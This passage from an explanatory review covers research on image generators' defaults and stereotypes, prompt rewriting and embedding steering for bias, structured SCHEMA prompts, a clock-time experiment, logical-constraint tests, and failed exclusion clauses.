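The differences in rating are too small to support a firm ranking, and Nano Banana 2's rating leaves out the prompts for which it returned no image, including 44% of the prompts about race. But the table shows that a generator can match nearly every neutral prompt and still have a strong default, since GPT Image 2 had both the best match and the highest stereotype rating.

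### What naming the attribute achieves

Naming the attribute in the prompt helps a lot. Qwen-Image showed the anti-stereotype in 5% of images when the prompt was neutral and in 48% when the prompt asked for it. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), a study of diversity in generated images, also found that generators tend to do better when the prompt states demographic attributes. But Qwen-Image followed requests for the stereotype 72% of the time, 24 percentage points more often than requests against it.

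Dai and colleagues then grouped the triplets by how many of their three neutral images showed the stereotype:

| Neutral images with the stereotype | Request for the stereotype succeeds | Request against it succeeds | Request against it yields the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| One or two | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| All three | 97% | 54% | 31% |

The gap is widest where the default is strongest because requests for the stereotype succeed more often there, not because requests against it succeed less often. The grouping partly explains the higher success rate. If all three neutral images already show a man, the generator can clearly draw a male mover and the judge can recognise one, so a 97% success rate is to be expected.

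The last column is better evidence that the default interferes. Without a default, failed requests against the stereotype mostly produced images with neither attribute. With a strong default, about two thirds of the failures showed the stereotype, as when a request for a woman mover produced a man.

The pattern also appeared with GPT-5.4 as the judge and on new images. On SD3, which was not used in the selection, requests in the strongest group succeeded 96% of the time when they asked for the stereotype and 38% of the time when they went against it. Nearly half of the images that should have shown the anti-stereotype showed the stereotype instead. The researchers did not run these requests on GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2, so the study doesn't show whether the leading commercial generators have the same gap.

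Some of the failures may come from attributes that are hard to see. A picture can't reliably show that someone is autistic or gay, so when the judge answers "neither", it's unclear whether the generator followed the request. The researchers identified socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality as categories with this problem. Leaving out the 151 triplets in these categories barely changes the result for the strongest defaults, at 97% against 54%. But the remaining categories still include contrasts that are hard to show, such as smart and dumb chess players, so the 54% may understate how well Qwen-Image follows requests for visible attributes.

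The paper also cautions that its grouping shows a correlation, not that the default causes the failures. If an attribute is easy to draw, that could explain both why it is a strong default and why requests that agree with it often succeed.

### Similar failures with common opposites

Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a similar problem unrelated to social groups. Generators asked for "mouse chasing cat" tend to draw a cat chasing a mouse. Malakouti and Kovashka infer that this happens because the training data contains many pictures of cats chasing mice, rather than because it contains few of mice chasing cats. Their evidence is that generators can draw "mouse chasing boy", which is also rare, and pictures of boys chasing mice are much less common than pictures of cats chasing mice.

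This would also fit a result in *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight older generators. The generators failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could draw the reverse pairing. If a common opposite causes the trouble, the bicycle clauses should be fairly safe, because a green bag on a rear rack has no single dominant alternative, though neither study tested that kind of prompt.

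### New defaults after a successful request

The woman mover example is not typical of all requests about gender. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used prompts of the form "a realistic photograph of a woman working as" a given occupation, and four generators drew the requested gender in 97% to 100% of images. The wording may matter, since "woman" is the main noun in these prompts but only modifies "mover" in the earlier one. The difference could also come from the generators or the choice of scenes, and neither study compared the two wordings directly.

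Even when the generators got the gender right, images generated from the same starting noise tended to show men doing the job and women posing for the camera. This difference appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it was larger for occupations with few women. The prompt did not say whether the person should be working or posing, so the generators used a different default for each gender.

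Naming one attribute can also shift another that the prompt leaves open. Luo and colleagues found that SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, drew women in 51% of images for "tennis player". When they added "South Asian", the share fell to 22%. A prompt rewriter that adds ethnicity to make images more varied could therefore make them less varied in gender.

### Rewriting with and without the stereotype

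A person who wants an image of a woman mover can ask for one, though the request sometimes fails. Dai and colleagues also studied neutral prompts. They had Qwen3-VL rewrite all 1,831 of them to make the images less stereotypical while keeping the subject and scene, then generated images from the results with Qwen-Image.

In one version, the rewriter received only the prompt and turned the mover into "a professional mover" in "work attire", which doesn't specify gender. In another, it also received the stereotype the benchmark had recorded for the prompt (that movers are men) and the contrasting attribute. It then wrote "A mover helping with relocation, regardless of gender."

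In an intermediate condition, the researchers used an automatic search to find the recorded stereotype that best matched the prompt. The search found the right one 40% of the time. In another test, they removed the right stereotype from the collection, so the search always returned one from a different prompt.

A rewritten prompt could lower the stereotype rating simply by producing a picture of something else, such as an empty room. The researchers therefore combined the rating with a check of whether the image still showed the original scene:

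S = 100 × mean[Y(1 − b/5)]

For each image, b is the stereotype rating from 0 to 5, and Y is 1 if the image matches the original neutral prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an image shows a male mover carrying boxes and has a rating of 4. It matches the prompt, so it scores 100 × 1 × (1 − 4/5) = 20. An image of a female mover with a rating of 1 would score 80. An empty room would score 0, however low its stereotype rating. S is the average score over all the images.

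| Information given to the rewriter | Average stereotype rating | Images that match the prompt | S | Change in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 | – |
| Prompt only | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 | −0.8 |
| Stereotype found by search | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 | +2.9 |
| Stereotype from another prompt | 2.97 | 73.9% | 26.2 | −1.2 |
| Right stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 | +8.6 |

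Every kind of rewriting lowered the stereotype rating but also made the images match the original prompt less often. Without the right stereotype, the poorer match cancelled out the lower stereotype rating. The small gain from searching is about what we would expect from a mixture of right and wrong results. If 40% of prompts gained 8.6 points and the rest lost 1.2, the average gain would be 2.7.

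The wrong results were often about a similar subject. For a prompt about an army commander, the recorded contrast was between "intimidating" and "kind and compassionate", but the search returned a contrast between smart and scruffy clothes. A rewriter that followed this result would change the commander's clothes, which were not the problem.

There are several reasons to treat the 8.6 points cautiously. The rewriter received the same stereotype that the judge used to rate the images, so it could target what was being scored. A general rewriter might have reduced some other stereotype without improving its score. S also increases as images move away from the stereotype, whether or not they are varied. A generator that drew every mover as a woman could therefore score very well while only replacing one default with another.

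Qwen3-VL wrote the new prompts and also judged the results. When the researchers had a different model, InternVL3, rate a sample of 297 triplets, its ratings again fell after rewriting with the right stereotype, from 1.65 to 1.42. But S showed no significant gain, changing by −1.9 (95% interval −5.6 to 1.6), while Qwen3-VL's ratings of the same images gave a gain of 6.1.

InternVL3's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-VL, so it is not clearly the better judge. It also gave the original images low ratings, which left less room for improvement. There is therefore fairly good evidence that rewriting reduces the stereotype, but only one judge's ratings suggest that this is worth making the images match the prompt less closely.

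### Other tests of bias-reducing rewriting

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, also found little benefit from rewriting the user's prompt. They scored how skewed the people in the images were by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (the most skewed). Rewriting moved the score from 0.859 to 0.850 on Qwen-Image, and from 0.857 to 0.862 on another generator, SANA1.5. One rewrite changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the settings but not necessarily the doctors.

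The researchers had more success with the instructions that tell the generator's built-in language model how to interpret prompts. A fixed instruction to be fair made the skew worse, with a score of 0.880 on Qwen-Image, but having the language model identify the likely stereotypes in each prompt and write instructions to suit lowered the score to 0.804. This supports the view that the remedy has to address the particular prompt, but it suggests that a language model can sometimes find the stereotype without a prepared collection. Finding it doesn't seem to be enough, though, because using the same procedure to rewrite user prompts had almost no effect.

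Describing the scene in more detail is also unlikely to remove a default. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations, some in settings unrelated to their work. The setting changed the composition and camera framing, but the typical clothes, tools and demographic traits often remained.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) reports better results from a rewriter that looks up relevant stereotypes in a collection of about 1,200 facts. A language model then checks each new prompt and sends it back for revision if it isn't good enough. The paper claims consistent improvement across eight generators, but its results are mixed. Racial balance across the whole set of images got worse on five of the eight, and gender balance got clearly worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The figures for GPT-Image-1 and GPT-5-image are identical throughout, which suggests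 a reporting error. The researchers did not test the same rewriter without the collection, so they can't show how much the lookup contributed.

### Steering the embeddings

Embedding steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the embeddings that the text encoder makes from it. Dai and colleagues tested it on the same neutral prompts, using this rule:

new embedding = e + α · [Enc(anti-stereotype text) − Enc(stereotype text)]

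Here e is the embedding of the neutral prompt, Enc is the text encoder and α sets the strength of the change. For the mover, the two texts can be "A woman mover helping with relocation" and "A man mover helping with relocation". Subtracting one text's embedding from the other's should remove what they have in common and leave mainly the difference in gender.

With those texts and α = 2, S rose by 9.5 points, slightly more than with the best rewriting, but only 67.5% of the images matched the original prompt, compared with 80.4% for rewriting. Halving the strength raised the share of matching images to 77.3% but reduced the gain in S to 6.9 points. Like rewriting, steering failed when it used a stereotype from another prompt.

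The two texts also had to differ as little as possible. In one version, a language model wrote them freely and contrasted a strong man lifting heavy boxes with a confident woman in a hard hat directing a team. Those texts differed in activity and clothing as well as gender. This version gave the lowest stereotype ratings, but only 23% of the images still matched the prompt, and S fell by 12.6 points.

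Other methods steer image generation at a later stage. *EquiSteer* (2026) adjusts the layers that bring the prompt into the image. It prepares a direction for each value of an attribute, such as each gender, and picks one at random for each image, so it aims for variety instead of always pushing away from the stereotype. It also checks whether to intervene. Someone still has to choose the attribute in advance.

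Chakraborty and colleagues developed a method that requires specifying only the attribute behind the stereotyped differences, in this case gender, instead of listing every detail that might be stereotyped. During the first steps of generation, the method follows the average of the predictions for "man" and "woman", and then switches to the gender that the user requested. Because the early steps settle much of the layout, the man and the woman end up in similar poses. This reduced the difference in pose, activity and related details by 79% to 97%, while the requested gender still appeared in at least 95% of images. However, the method requires access to the generation process, which users of commercial generators usually don't have.

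## Labelled clauses and the clock experiment

People who use commercial generators can usually only change the prompt or attach a picture to it. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (Cazzaniga, 2026) proposes writing the prompt as short labelled clauses instead of descriptive prose, which is a very full form of structured rewriting. The paper reports that images complied with more than 90% of the required items. In October 2026, Cazzaniga published a controlled experiment with clocks, in which a careful description of the hands worked no better than writing the time.

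### Seven labels and three levels

Cazzaniga produces images professionally and designed SCHEMA for one generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, also known as Nano Banana Pro. The standard prompt has seven labels. Subject, Style, Lighting, Background and Composition describe the picture. Mandatory and Prohibitions each list three to ten items, the first for what the image must get right and the second for what to keep out of it. Anyone should be able to check a mandatory item by looking at the image, so at the most detailed level the writer replaces words like "beautiful" with colour codes, colour temperatures and lens lengths.

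The method has three levels, with Italian names:

| Level | Form of the prompt | Time to write | Intended user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | Ordinary language | Under 1 minute | About 5% |
| MEDIO | Seven labels | About 5 minutes | About 85% |
| AVANZATO | Seven labels and five optional ones | Over 15 minutes | 95–98% |

The percentages are design targets, not measurements. The purpose of BASE is to find out what the generator draws when the user leaves nearly everything open, so its images are not for use. For the bicycle, this would mean running "a bicycle against a wall with a bag on it" several times to look for defaults. A MEDIO version could then read:

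- **Subject:** one bicycle with a black frame and a rear rack; one dark green canvas bag, about half as tall as the rear wheel
- **Style:** realistic street photograph
- **Lighting:** soft daylight under an overcast sky
- **Background:** a red brick wall directly behind the bicycle
- **Composition:** side view at eye level, whole bicycle in the frame, front wheel toward the right edge
- **Mandatory:** exactly one bag; the bag hangs from the rear rack; the bag is on the side facing the viewer
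- **Prohibitions:** no people, no animals, no lettering on the wall

An AVANZATO version would replace "dark green" with a colour code such as #1F4D2B, specify the daylight's colour temperature in kelvins, and perhaps add a photograph of the bag under an optional Reference label.

The form makes the writer specify details that the five plain bicycle clauses left open, such as the lighting and the height of the camera. But none of the labels covers where one object sits relative to another. The side the bag is on appears here only because the Mandatory list can include any detail, and a writer could fill in all seven labels without thinking of it.

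Exact numbers may also determine less of the image than they appear to. Cazzaniga suspects that the generator treats colour temperatures as roughly warm, neutral or cool, so 3200 K and 3500 K would look the same. This suspicion is based on everyday use, not on measurements of the images.

SCHEMA discourages asking the generator to correct its own picture. When a user feeds an image back in, the generator redraws it instead of copying it, and small errors build up with each round. Cazzaniga therefore advises putting every requirement into one prompt and, if the image fails, rewriting the prompt and starting again. SCHEMA also includes a short decision tree that directs users to other tools for some jobs, such as those that need pixel-precise geometry.

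### What the compliance figures measure

The evidence for SCHEMA comes from 621 structured prompts that Cazzaniga used between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 546 were for property, product and editorial images, storyboards and advertising campaigns. By Cazzaniga's own assessment, the images complied with 91% of the mandatory items and 94% of the prohibitions.

The other 75 prompts produced about 300 infographics, and more than 95% came out right the first time. The main failure was misplaced text, such as a label that appeared in the centre instead of the upper left. This happened in roughly 3% to 4% of images, while 1% to 2% had a wrong, missing or repeated letter. These two rates are from memory, because nobody kept an exact count of failures. The result is respectable for images full of text, and readers can check the spelling because the infographics appeared in public posts.

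The 91% and 94% compliance rates are harder to check. One person wrote the prompts and judged the results, mostly during confidential paid work for clients. Many of the totals are estimates reconstructed from chat sessions. The data also leave out corrections that nobody wrote down. Missing these failures would make the compliance rates too high, although the paper calls the resulting bias conservative.

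The rates are also per item rather than per image. Suppose a prompt has five mandatory items and five prohibitions, and each succeeds independently at the reported rate. The chance that one image satisfies all ten is then

0.91⁵ × 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.46

In practice, failures probably cluster in the more difficult images, which would make the share of perfect images higher than 46%. But even with a compliance rate above 90%, many images can still need to be redone.

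Another problem is that nobody measured how often the images would have complied without the clauses. One of the paper's examples, a prompt for a photograph of a living room, requires "verticals perfectly straight". Published interior photographs usually have straight verticals, so the generator might well draw them anyway. The same prompt prohibits converging verticals, which repeats the requirement in negative form. It also lists "professional photography standards" as mandatory, though a person can hardly verify that by looking.

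This overlap also weakens the paper's case for prohibitions. Cazzaniga takes the gap between 91% and 94% as a reason to rephrase requirements negatively where possible, for example as "no blurred edges" instead of "all edges sharp". But the two lists mostly contained different requirements, so the gap may reflect their content rather than their wording, and exclusions have backfired in other experiments.

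### Structured prompts against prose

To separate the effect of the method from the abilities of the generator, Cazzaniga compared AVANZATO prompts with prose prompts that contained the same information. The generator made ten images from each prompt, and two raters counted how many had the same composition, main colours, contents and general lighting as the majority. Prose prompts gave 3 to 6 matching images out of ten, depending on the type of work, and AVANZATO prompts gave 7 to 9.

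That is a big difference, and consistency is useful to someone who needs a matching set of product photographs. But images can be consistent without being faithful to the prompt, since ten images with the bag on the wrong side of the bicycle would still score ten out of ten.

The labels could make the images more alike either by helping the generator follow what the prompt states or by making it repeat the same default for whatever the prompt leaves open. In the second case, a structured prompt would make hallucinated details harder to notice. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper also does not report the number of trials, how closely the raters agreed, or whether they knew which prompt had produced each batch.

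Forty people tried all three levels at a workshop and reported that the higher levels gave them more control. The workshop had no questionnaire, so this is informal feedback from people who had just learned the method from its supporters.

### An earlier framework for architecture

*A Structured Prompt Framework for AI-Generated Biophilic Architectural Spaces* (Lee and Park, *Journal of Building Engineering*, 2025) is a close predecessor of SCHEMA. Biophilic design brings plants, water, daylight and natural materials into buildings. The framework divides a prompt into five parts: the subject, its attributes, the mood, the time and background, and a negative prompt that lists what to leave out.

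Cazzaniga reports that experts judged the images up to 75% better in "domain fidelity" and over 60% better in spatial integration than images from unstructured prompts. Unlike the batch comparison, these ratings concern whether the images show the right things. But the percentages depend heavily on the rating scale, and "up to" describes the best case, so it is unclear how much a typical image improved.

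A follow-up, *Generative AI for Biophilic Design in Historic Urban Alleys* (Lee and Park, 2025), adapted the framework to old alleys in Daegu, South Korea. It kept the biophilic part and added two others. One sets the resolution and style of the image, and the other describes the type of place and how its objects are arranged. Placement therefore has its own slot, unlike in SCHEMA.

They also further trained the generator, a Flux model, on 40 photographs of the alleys. On a standard score of how different two images look, the average distance from real photographs was 0.67 with the prompt alone and 0.36 after the extra training. Training on pictures of a place should improve a model's likenesses of it, so the comparison isn't an even one, but it does show how much about a particular alley the labelled description failed to convey.

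### Three clocks and four prompts

Clocks are a convenient test of whether an explicit clause can overcome a generator's default. Advertisers have set watches to ten past ten for decades, and generators tend to draw the same time. A reader can check whether an image follows the prompt from the angles of the two hands, without judging its style or quality.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked generators for three identical clocks in a row, set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The clocks were wristwatches, wall clocks or old-fashioned alarm clocks, and the order of the times changed between rounds. All the prompts used labelled clauses and described the clocks, hands, setting and lighting in the same way. Only the request about the time varied:

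- **No time:** the prompt did not specify what the clocks should show.
- **Digits:** the prompt listed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 from left to right.
- **Words:** the prompt located each hand relative to the numerals. For 2:35, it put the hour hand "seven twelfths of the way" between the 2 and the 3, and the minute hand exactly at the 7.
- **Words and a drawing:** the prompt had the same description as in the words condition, and a plain diagram of the three dials accompanied it. An extra line told the generator to take only the angles and order of the hands from the diagram.

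A script drew the diagrams, so they contained no mistakes from an image generator. In the main study, on the platform Magnific, 52 generators received the prompt that specified no time. The 20 current generators also received the other versions, with nine images for each. Twelve of the 20 were available on a second platform, Higgsfield, where the experiment ran again with 18 images per generator and condition. Cazzaniga kept the first image from each request instead of choosing the best.

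Two AI models read all 1,799 images, including those from an earlier pilot, without knowing which generator had made each image, what the prompt was or which times were correct. They reported where each hand pointed, and fixed rules turned the positions into a verdict. A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of its target and the hour hand within 0.6 hours. An image was fully correct only if it had exactly three clocks and all three were correct.

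The two readers gave the same verdict on 96.0% of dials in the main study and 97.3% on Higgsfield. A third AI model settled most of the disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the last 20 of 5,385 dials. This is far better evidence than the assessments behind SCHEMA. However, AI models often misread clocks, and nobody has yet checked a sample of the dials on which both readers agreed.

### Digits, words and a drawing

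With no time in the prompt, 67% of the images from the 52 generators had all three clocks at 10:10. The results for the 20 current generators were:

| Request | Images with all three clocks correct | Images with all three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing | 75% | 2% |

Two of the generators do not accept a general reference image, so the last row covers the other 18. Cazzaniga compared the conditions for those 18 using matched images. The words did 4 percentage points worse than the digits, but the 95% interval runs from −10 to +1, so there may be no real difference. Adding the drawing gave 37 points more than digits (28 to 45) and 41 points more than words alone (33 to 49).

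On Higgsfield, the 12 generators got 54% of images fully correct with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The same generators had scored 52%, 45% and 80% on Magnific. The drawing's advantage over digits on Higgsfield was 22 points (15 to 29), smaller than in the main study because several of the 12 were already close to perfect without it. The replication makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one platform or one batch of images, but it does not show whether the result holds for other generators, since all 12 were in the original study.

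Writing the time in the prompt reduced the share of images in which every clock showed 10:10 from 69% to 21%. But even when the time was given in digits, about two thirds of the images from current generators had at least one clock showing the wrong time.

### Why a fuller description might not help

The words condition tests a piece of SCHEMA's advice, which Cazzaniga describes as specifying positions by construction, relative to visible landmarks, instead of by name or number. The generator has to convert "2:35" into two angles. A careful prompt writer whose digits had failed would naturally try the words condition next, since it does this conversion for the generator, but it gave no measurable benefit.

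The experiment does not show that labels are useless, because all four versions had them and none was in ordinary prose. It also tested only three clock times, and hand angles are an unusually fine spatial requirement. "The bag hangs from the rear rack" may be much easier to follow than a clause giving a hand's position in twelfths, because it names a part of the bicycle and leaves some room for error.

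There are small signs that words and digits fail differently. Generators swapped the hour and minute hands on 8% of the dials with words and 5% with digits. When Cazzaniga tightened the tolerances to 2.5 minutes and 0.3 hours, words did better than digits on Higgsfield (31% of images fully correct against 25%) but not on Magnific (17% against 19%). The description may help a capable generator place the hour hand between two numerals rather than directly on one, but the evidence is too mixed to say more.

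In six of the pilot study's images, the requested time appeared on the dial as text while the hands stayed at 10:10. One generator, Seedream 4 4K, printed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in small windows like the date window on a watch. The requested time had evidently reached the picture, but as text rather than as hand positions. The difficulty may therefore lie in turning a description into geometry, and if so, a longer description would not remove it. Cazzaniga offers this as one reading among others, since the experiment did not test how the generators work internally.

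### The spread between generators

The 34% average for digits describes hardly any individual generator. Eleven of the 20 got none of their nine images fully correct, while eight got at least five. The table gives some of the results from Magnific:

| Generator | Dials at 10:10 with no time (of 27) | Digits (of 9 images) | Words (of 9) | Words and a drawing (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
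| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time from text alone, on both platforms. MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, gave the time in digits or gave a full description. Someone with access to several generators could therefore gain far more by switching generators than by rewording the prompt.

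A strong default doesn't necessarily prevent a generator from following the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when no time was specified, yet it drew all the times correctly when they were given in digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely defaulted to 10:10 but never got a whole image right from text, in 18 attempts on Magnific and 36 on Higgsfield. Its failures must have another cause, most likely difficulty setting the hands to any particular angle. This supports the caution of Dai and colleagues, who could not establish that strong stereotypes caused the failures in their tests.

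SCHEMA was designed for Nano Banana Pro. On Higgsfield, where this generator made more images, 3 of 18 were right with digits, 7 of 18 with words and 8 of 18 with the drawing, all far below 91%. Words may have helped this generator a little, but 18 images per condition are too few to be confident.

Both figures can be accurate because they concern different requirements. The generator probably produces straight verticals in a living room photograph by default, whereas a watch showing 2:35 goes against its default. Clocks may also be among the precise geometric tasks that SCHEMA sends to other tools. A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the generator would have done the same thing unprompted.

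### Reference images as an alternative to words

The drawing helped most with generators that had got no images fully correct with digits. The 18 generators that accepted the drawing produced 60 more fully correct images with it than with digits, and nine generators that had got none right with digits accounted for 48 of those. Two of the nine, MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite, went from no correct images to nine out of nine.

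Exactly what helped is less certain. The diagram showed the right angles but also a plain dial, and some generators copied its flat look despite the instruction to use it only for the hands. A simpler dial may be easier for generators to draw correctly and for the AI readers to read. The condition also combined the diagram with the long description, so the experiment cannot show whether the description helped. Cazzaniga suggests testing digits with a diagram, and a diagram without hands, to separate these effects.

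For the bicycle, a rough side view with a rectangle hanging from the rear rack would show the bag's side, placement and approximate size, and a clause could give the colour. Whoever draws the sketch must still choose where the bag goes.

A sketch also has to show details the user may not care about, such as the shape of the handlebars. The generator may copy these as if they were requirements, just as it flattened the clocks, so the prompt has to explain which parts of the drawing matter. Cazzaniga adds, from working experience, that Gemini 3 Pro Image accepts up to 14 reference images but gives the most coherent results with one to three, and that it seems to follow low-contrast images more closely. Nobody has tested the effect of contrast systematically.

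### Spelling out a logical constraint

More explicit wording also made little difference in a test that did not involve clocks. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) asked four generators for simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each prompt gave the number of objects and one logical constraint, for example that every cube must have a sphere behind it. The researchers wrote each of the 355 constraints in a short form and in a long form that states which objects it applies to.

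Two of the researchers marked the objects in every image by hand, and a logic program checked whether the scene satisfied the prompt. GPT-Image-2 succeeded on 58% of the short prompts and 61% of the long ones. The other three generators' success rates barely differed between short and long prompts. Gemini 3 Pro Image succeeded about 85% of the time, while FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image succeeded less than 4% of the time even after extra training on this kind of scene. Better wording was unlikely to help these two because they usually drew the wrong number of objects or broke the constraint in some other way, and half of Qwen-Image's pictures contained deformed shapes.

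Counting errors also affect how to read the result for GPT-Image-2. When Abraham and colleagues ignored errors in the total number of objects, its success rate rose from 58% to 83%. More than half of its failures were therefore miscounts, which a clearer statement of the logic probably would not correct. The constraint itself accounted for only about 17 points of failure, so a gain of three points is less trivial than it first appears. The researchers made one image per prompt at the generator's low-quality setting, and better settings might change the figures.

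Adding more constraints had a much larger effect than rewording one. Gemini 3 Pro Image satisfied 85% of prompts with one constraint, 48% with three and 20% with six. GPT-Image-2 fell from 58% to 20% and then to zero. If Gemini had met each constraint independently 85% of the time, it would have satisfied about 61% of prompts with three and 37% with six. The clauses therefore seem to have interfered with one another, though the comparison is rough because there were only 25 sets of each size and they contained a different mix of constraints.

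Structured rewriting replaces one sentence with many clauses, and the more clauses there are, the less likely the image is to satisfy them all. It is better to include clauses only for the details the user cares about. Some kinds of clause are also likely to fail more often than others. Gemini satisfied 91% to 98% of constraints on single objects, such as their colour or shape, but only 53% of constraints that applied to every pair of objects in a certain arrangement. Most of the bicycle clauses resemble the single-object constraints.

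Checking the result automatically is harder for good generators than for poor ones. Abraham and colleagues tried a version of question-based scoring on the same images. It distinguished correct images from incorrect ones fairly well for FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, whose mistakes were obvious. For GPT-Image-2 and Gemini it was close to guessing, because it missed subtle errors such as a reversed relation. A question about which side the bag hangs on could miss an error in the same way.

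A long list of clauses can also contradict itself. For example, if the front wheel is toward the right edge of the image, a bag can't be on the bicycle's own left side and also face the viewer. Abraham and colleagues included prompts with such contradictions and told the generators to return an empty scene for them. Gemini did so for 23% of these prompts. The other generators almost always drew a scene anyway, which broke at least one of the clauses.

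## Clauses that say what to leave out

A constrained prompt usually lists exclusions as well as requirements. The labelled bicycle prompt ruled out people, animals and lettering, and someone who wants bare handlebars might add "no basket". But that adds the word "basket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. Developers give conflicting advice about this. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends stating exclusions, such as unwanted text, logos or watermarks. Google's *Gemini image generation best practices* recommends describing an empty, deserted street instead of writing "no cars", although its suggested wording still ends with "no signs of traffic".

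### Things a prompt mentions but does not ask for

In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues treat failed exclusions as one case of a broader problem, which they call over-realization. It occurs when something the prompt mentions, the target, appears in the image in a way the prompt doesn't call for. They identify four situations in which this can happen:

- **Negation:** the prompt asks for a bathroom with no horse in it, and the image contains a horse.
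- **Mental states:** a girl in a maths class wonders whether she can buy apple juice afterwards. A bottle on her desk would be over-realization, but a bottle in a thought bubble would not.
- **Comparisons:** the prompt is "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", and the image contains a tiger.
- **Hidden objects:** Tom is reading a letter, and the image turns the page toward the viewer so that the words are legible, which means Tom can't see them.

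The horse is a misalignment because the prompt ruled it out. The tiger fits neither of the usual categories, because the prompt mentions a tiger without requesting or forbidding one.

Over-realization is disruptive if the target contradicts the prompt or stops the picture from making sense, as when the coach has a tiger's head. It is silent if the picture still holds together, as when a tiger appears on the team's emblem and banner. The researchers count disruptive cases as errors and silent ones as warnings. An image is correct if it leaves the target out or shows it in an acceptable form, such as a poster with a tiger looming behind the coach.

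Silent cases, such as a tiger emblem that some readers may consider a good touch, are rarely accidents. When an open generator produced one, a second image from the same prompt with a different seed over-realized the target 90% of the time, and about a third of the second images were disruptive.

### How the study measured it

The OverReal benchmark has 698 prompts. The 200 negation prompts come from templates, and people wrote the other 498. Gemini generated three images for each human-written prompt, and the researchers kept the prompt only if at least one image over-realized the target. The results for mental states, comparisons and hidden objects therefore come only from prompts that had already caused a failure, and would overstate how often such prompts fail in general.

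The researchers ran the prompts on three proprietary and five open systems. Claude Opus 5 labelled the images for the main results by answering a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tiger appears anywhere and whether it makes the scene absurd. To check this automatic judge, the researchers had two people each label 2,841 images independently.

The judge agreed with the human labels on whether an image was over-realized or correct with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. The two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.75. On hidden objects, the judge's agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.60, compared with 0.79 between the annotators, so those results are less certain.

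A target might also appear because it belongs in the scene. To check for this, the researchers replaced the target word with a blank and generated new images. The target appeared in at most 9% of these images for any system and situation, so very few of the failures were coincidences.

### Which systems over-realize

The table shows the share of images that over-realized the target. The first three systems are proprietary. The last column excludes the results for real prompts, which come from a separate test.

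| System | Negation, templates | Negation, real prompts | Mental states | Comparisons | Hidden objects | All 698 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2% | 28% | 61% | 51% | 69% | 43% |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 8% | 55% | 53% | 32% | 83% | 41% |
| Nano Banana | 12% | 38% | 56% | 41% | 95% | 49% |
| SD3.5-Medium | 34% | 69% | 87% | 40% | 78% | 54% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 70% | 73% | 39% | 75% | 53% |
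| OmniGen2 | 51% | 67% | 86% | 45% | 81% | 61% |
| SD3.5-Large | 64% | 70% | 84% | 61% | 76% | 68% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 72% | 89% | 62% | 89% | 73% |

Overall rates ranged from 41% to 73%. The gap between proprietary and open systems was widest for templated negation, where rates were at most 12% for proprietary systems and 34% to 64% for open ones. There was no gap for hidden objects. Most failures with comparisons were silent, and disruptive ones made up only 7% to 28% of images.

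For the test on real prompts, the researchers searched two public collections of prompts people had written for their own purposes. In a random sample of 10,000, about 2% fell into one of the four situations. Only 11 of those involved mental states or hidden objects, so the researchers searched the collections for more and ended up with 397 prompts. Averaged over all eight systems, the failure rate was 60% for negation, 51% for mental states, 28% for comparisons and 80% for hidden objects. One researcher relabelled 202 of the images without seeing the judge's answers. Correcting for the differences between the researcher's labels and the judge's lowered the rates to 51%, 42%, 26% and 68%.

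The failures therefore do not come only from how the researchers selected the prompts. For negation, the proprietary systems failed on 28% to 55% of the real prompts, which were harder than the templates.

### Why some exclusions are harder than others

The templates mostly exclude unrelated objects, such as a horse in a bathroom. Real users more often wanted to remove part of the subject, such as the nose from a face or the laces from shoes. In these cases the exclusion has to override what the model would draw by default.

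Park, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Negation without Confusion*. They argue that the prompt "a bakery without bread" fails because generators learn to associate bakeries with bread, whereas bread is easy to keep out of an ordinary room. Their evidence is mainly a few example images, but the contrast fits the difference between templates and real prompts.

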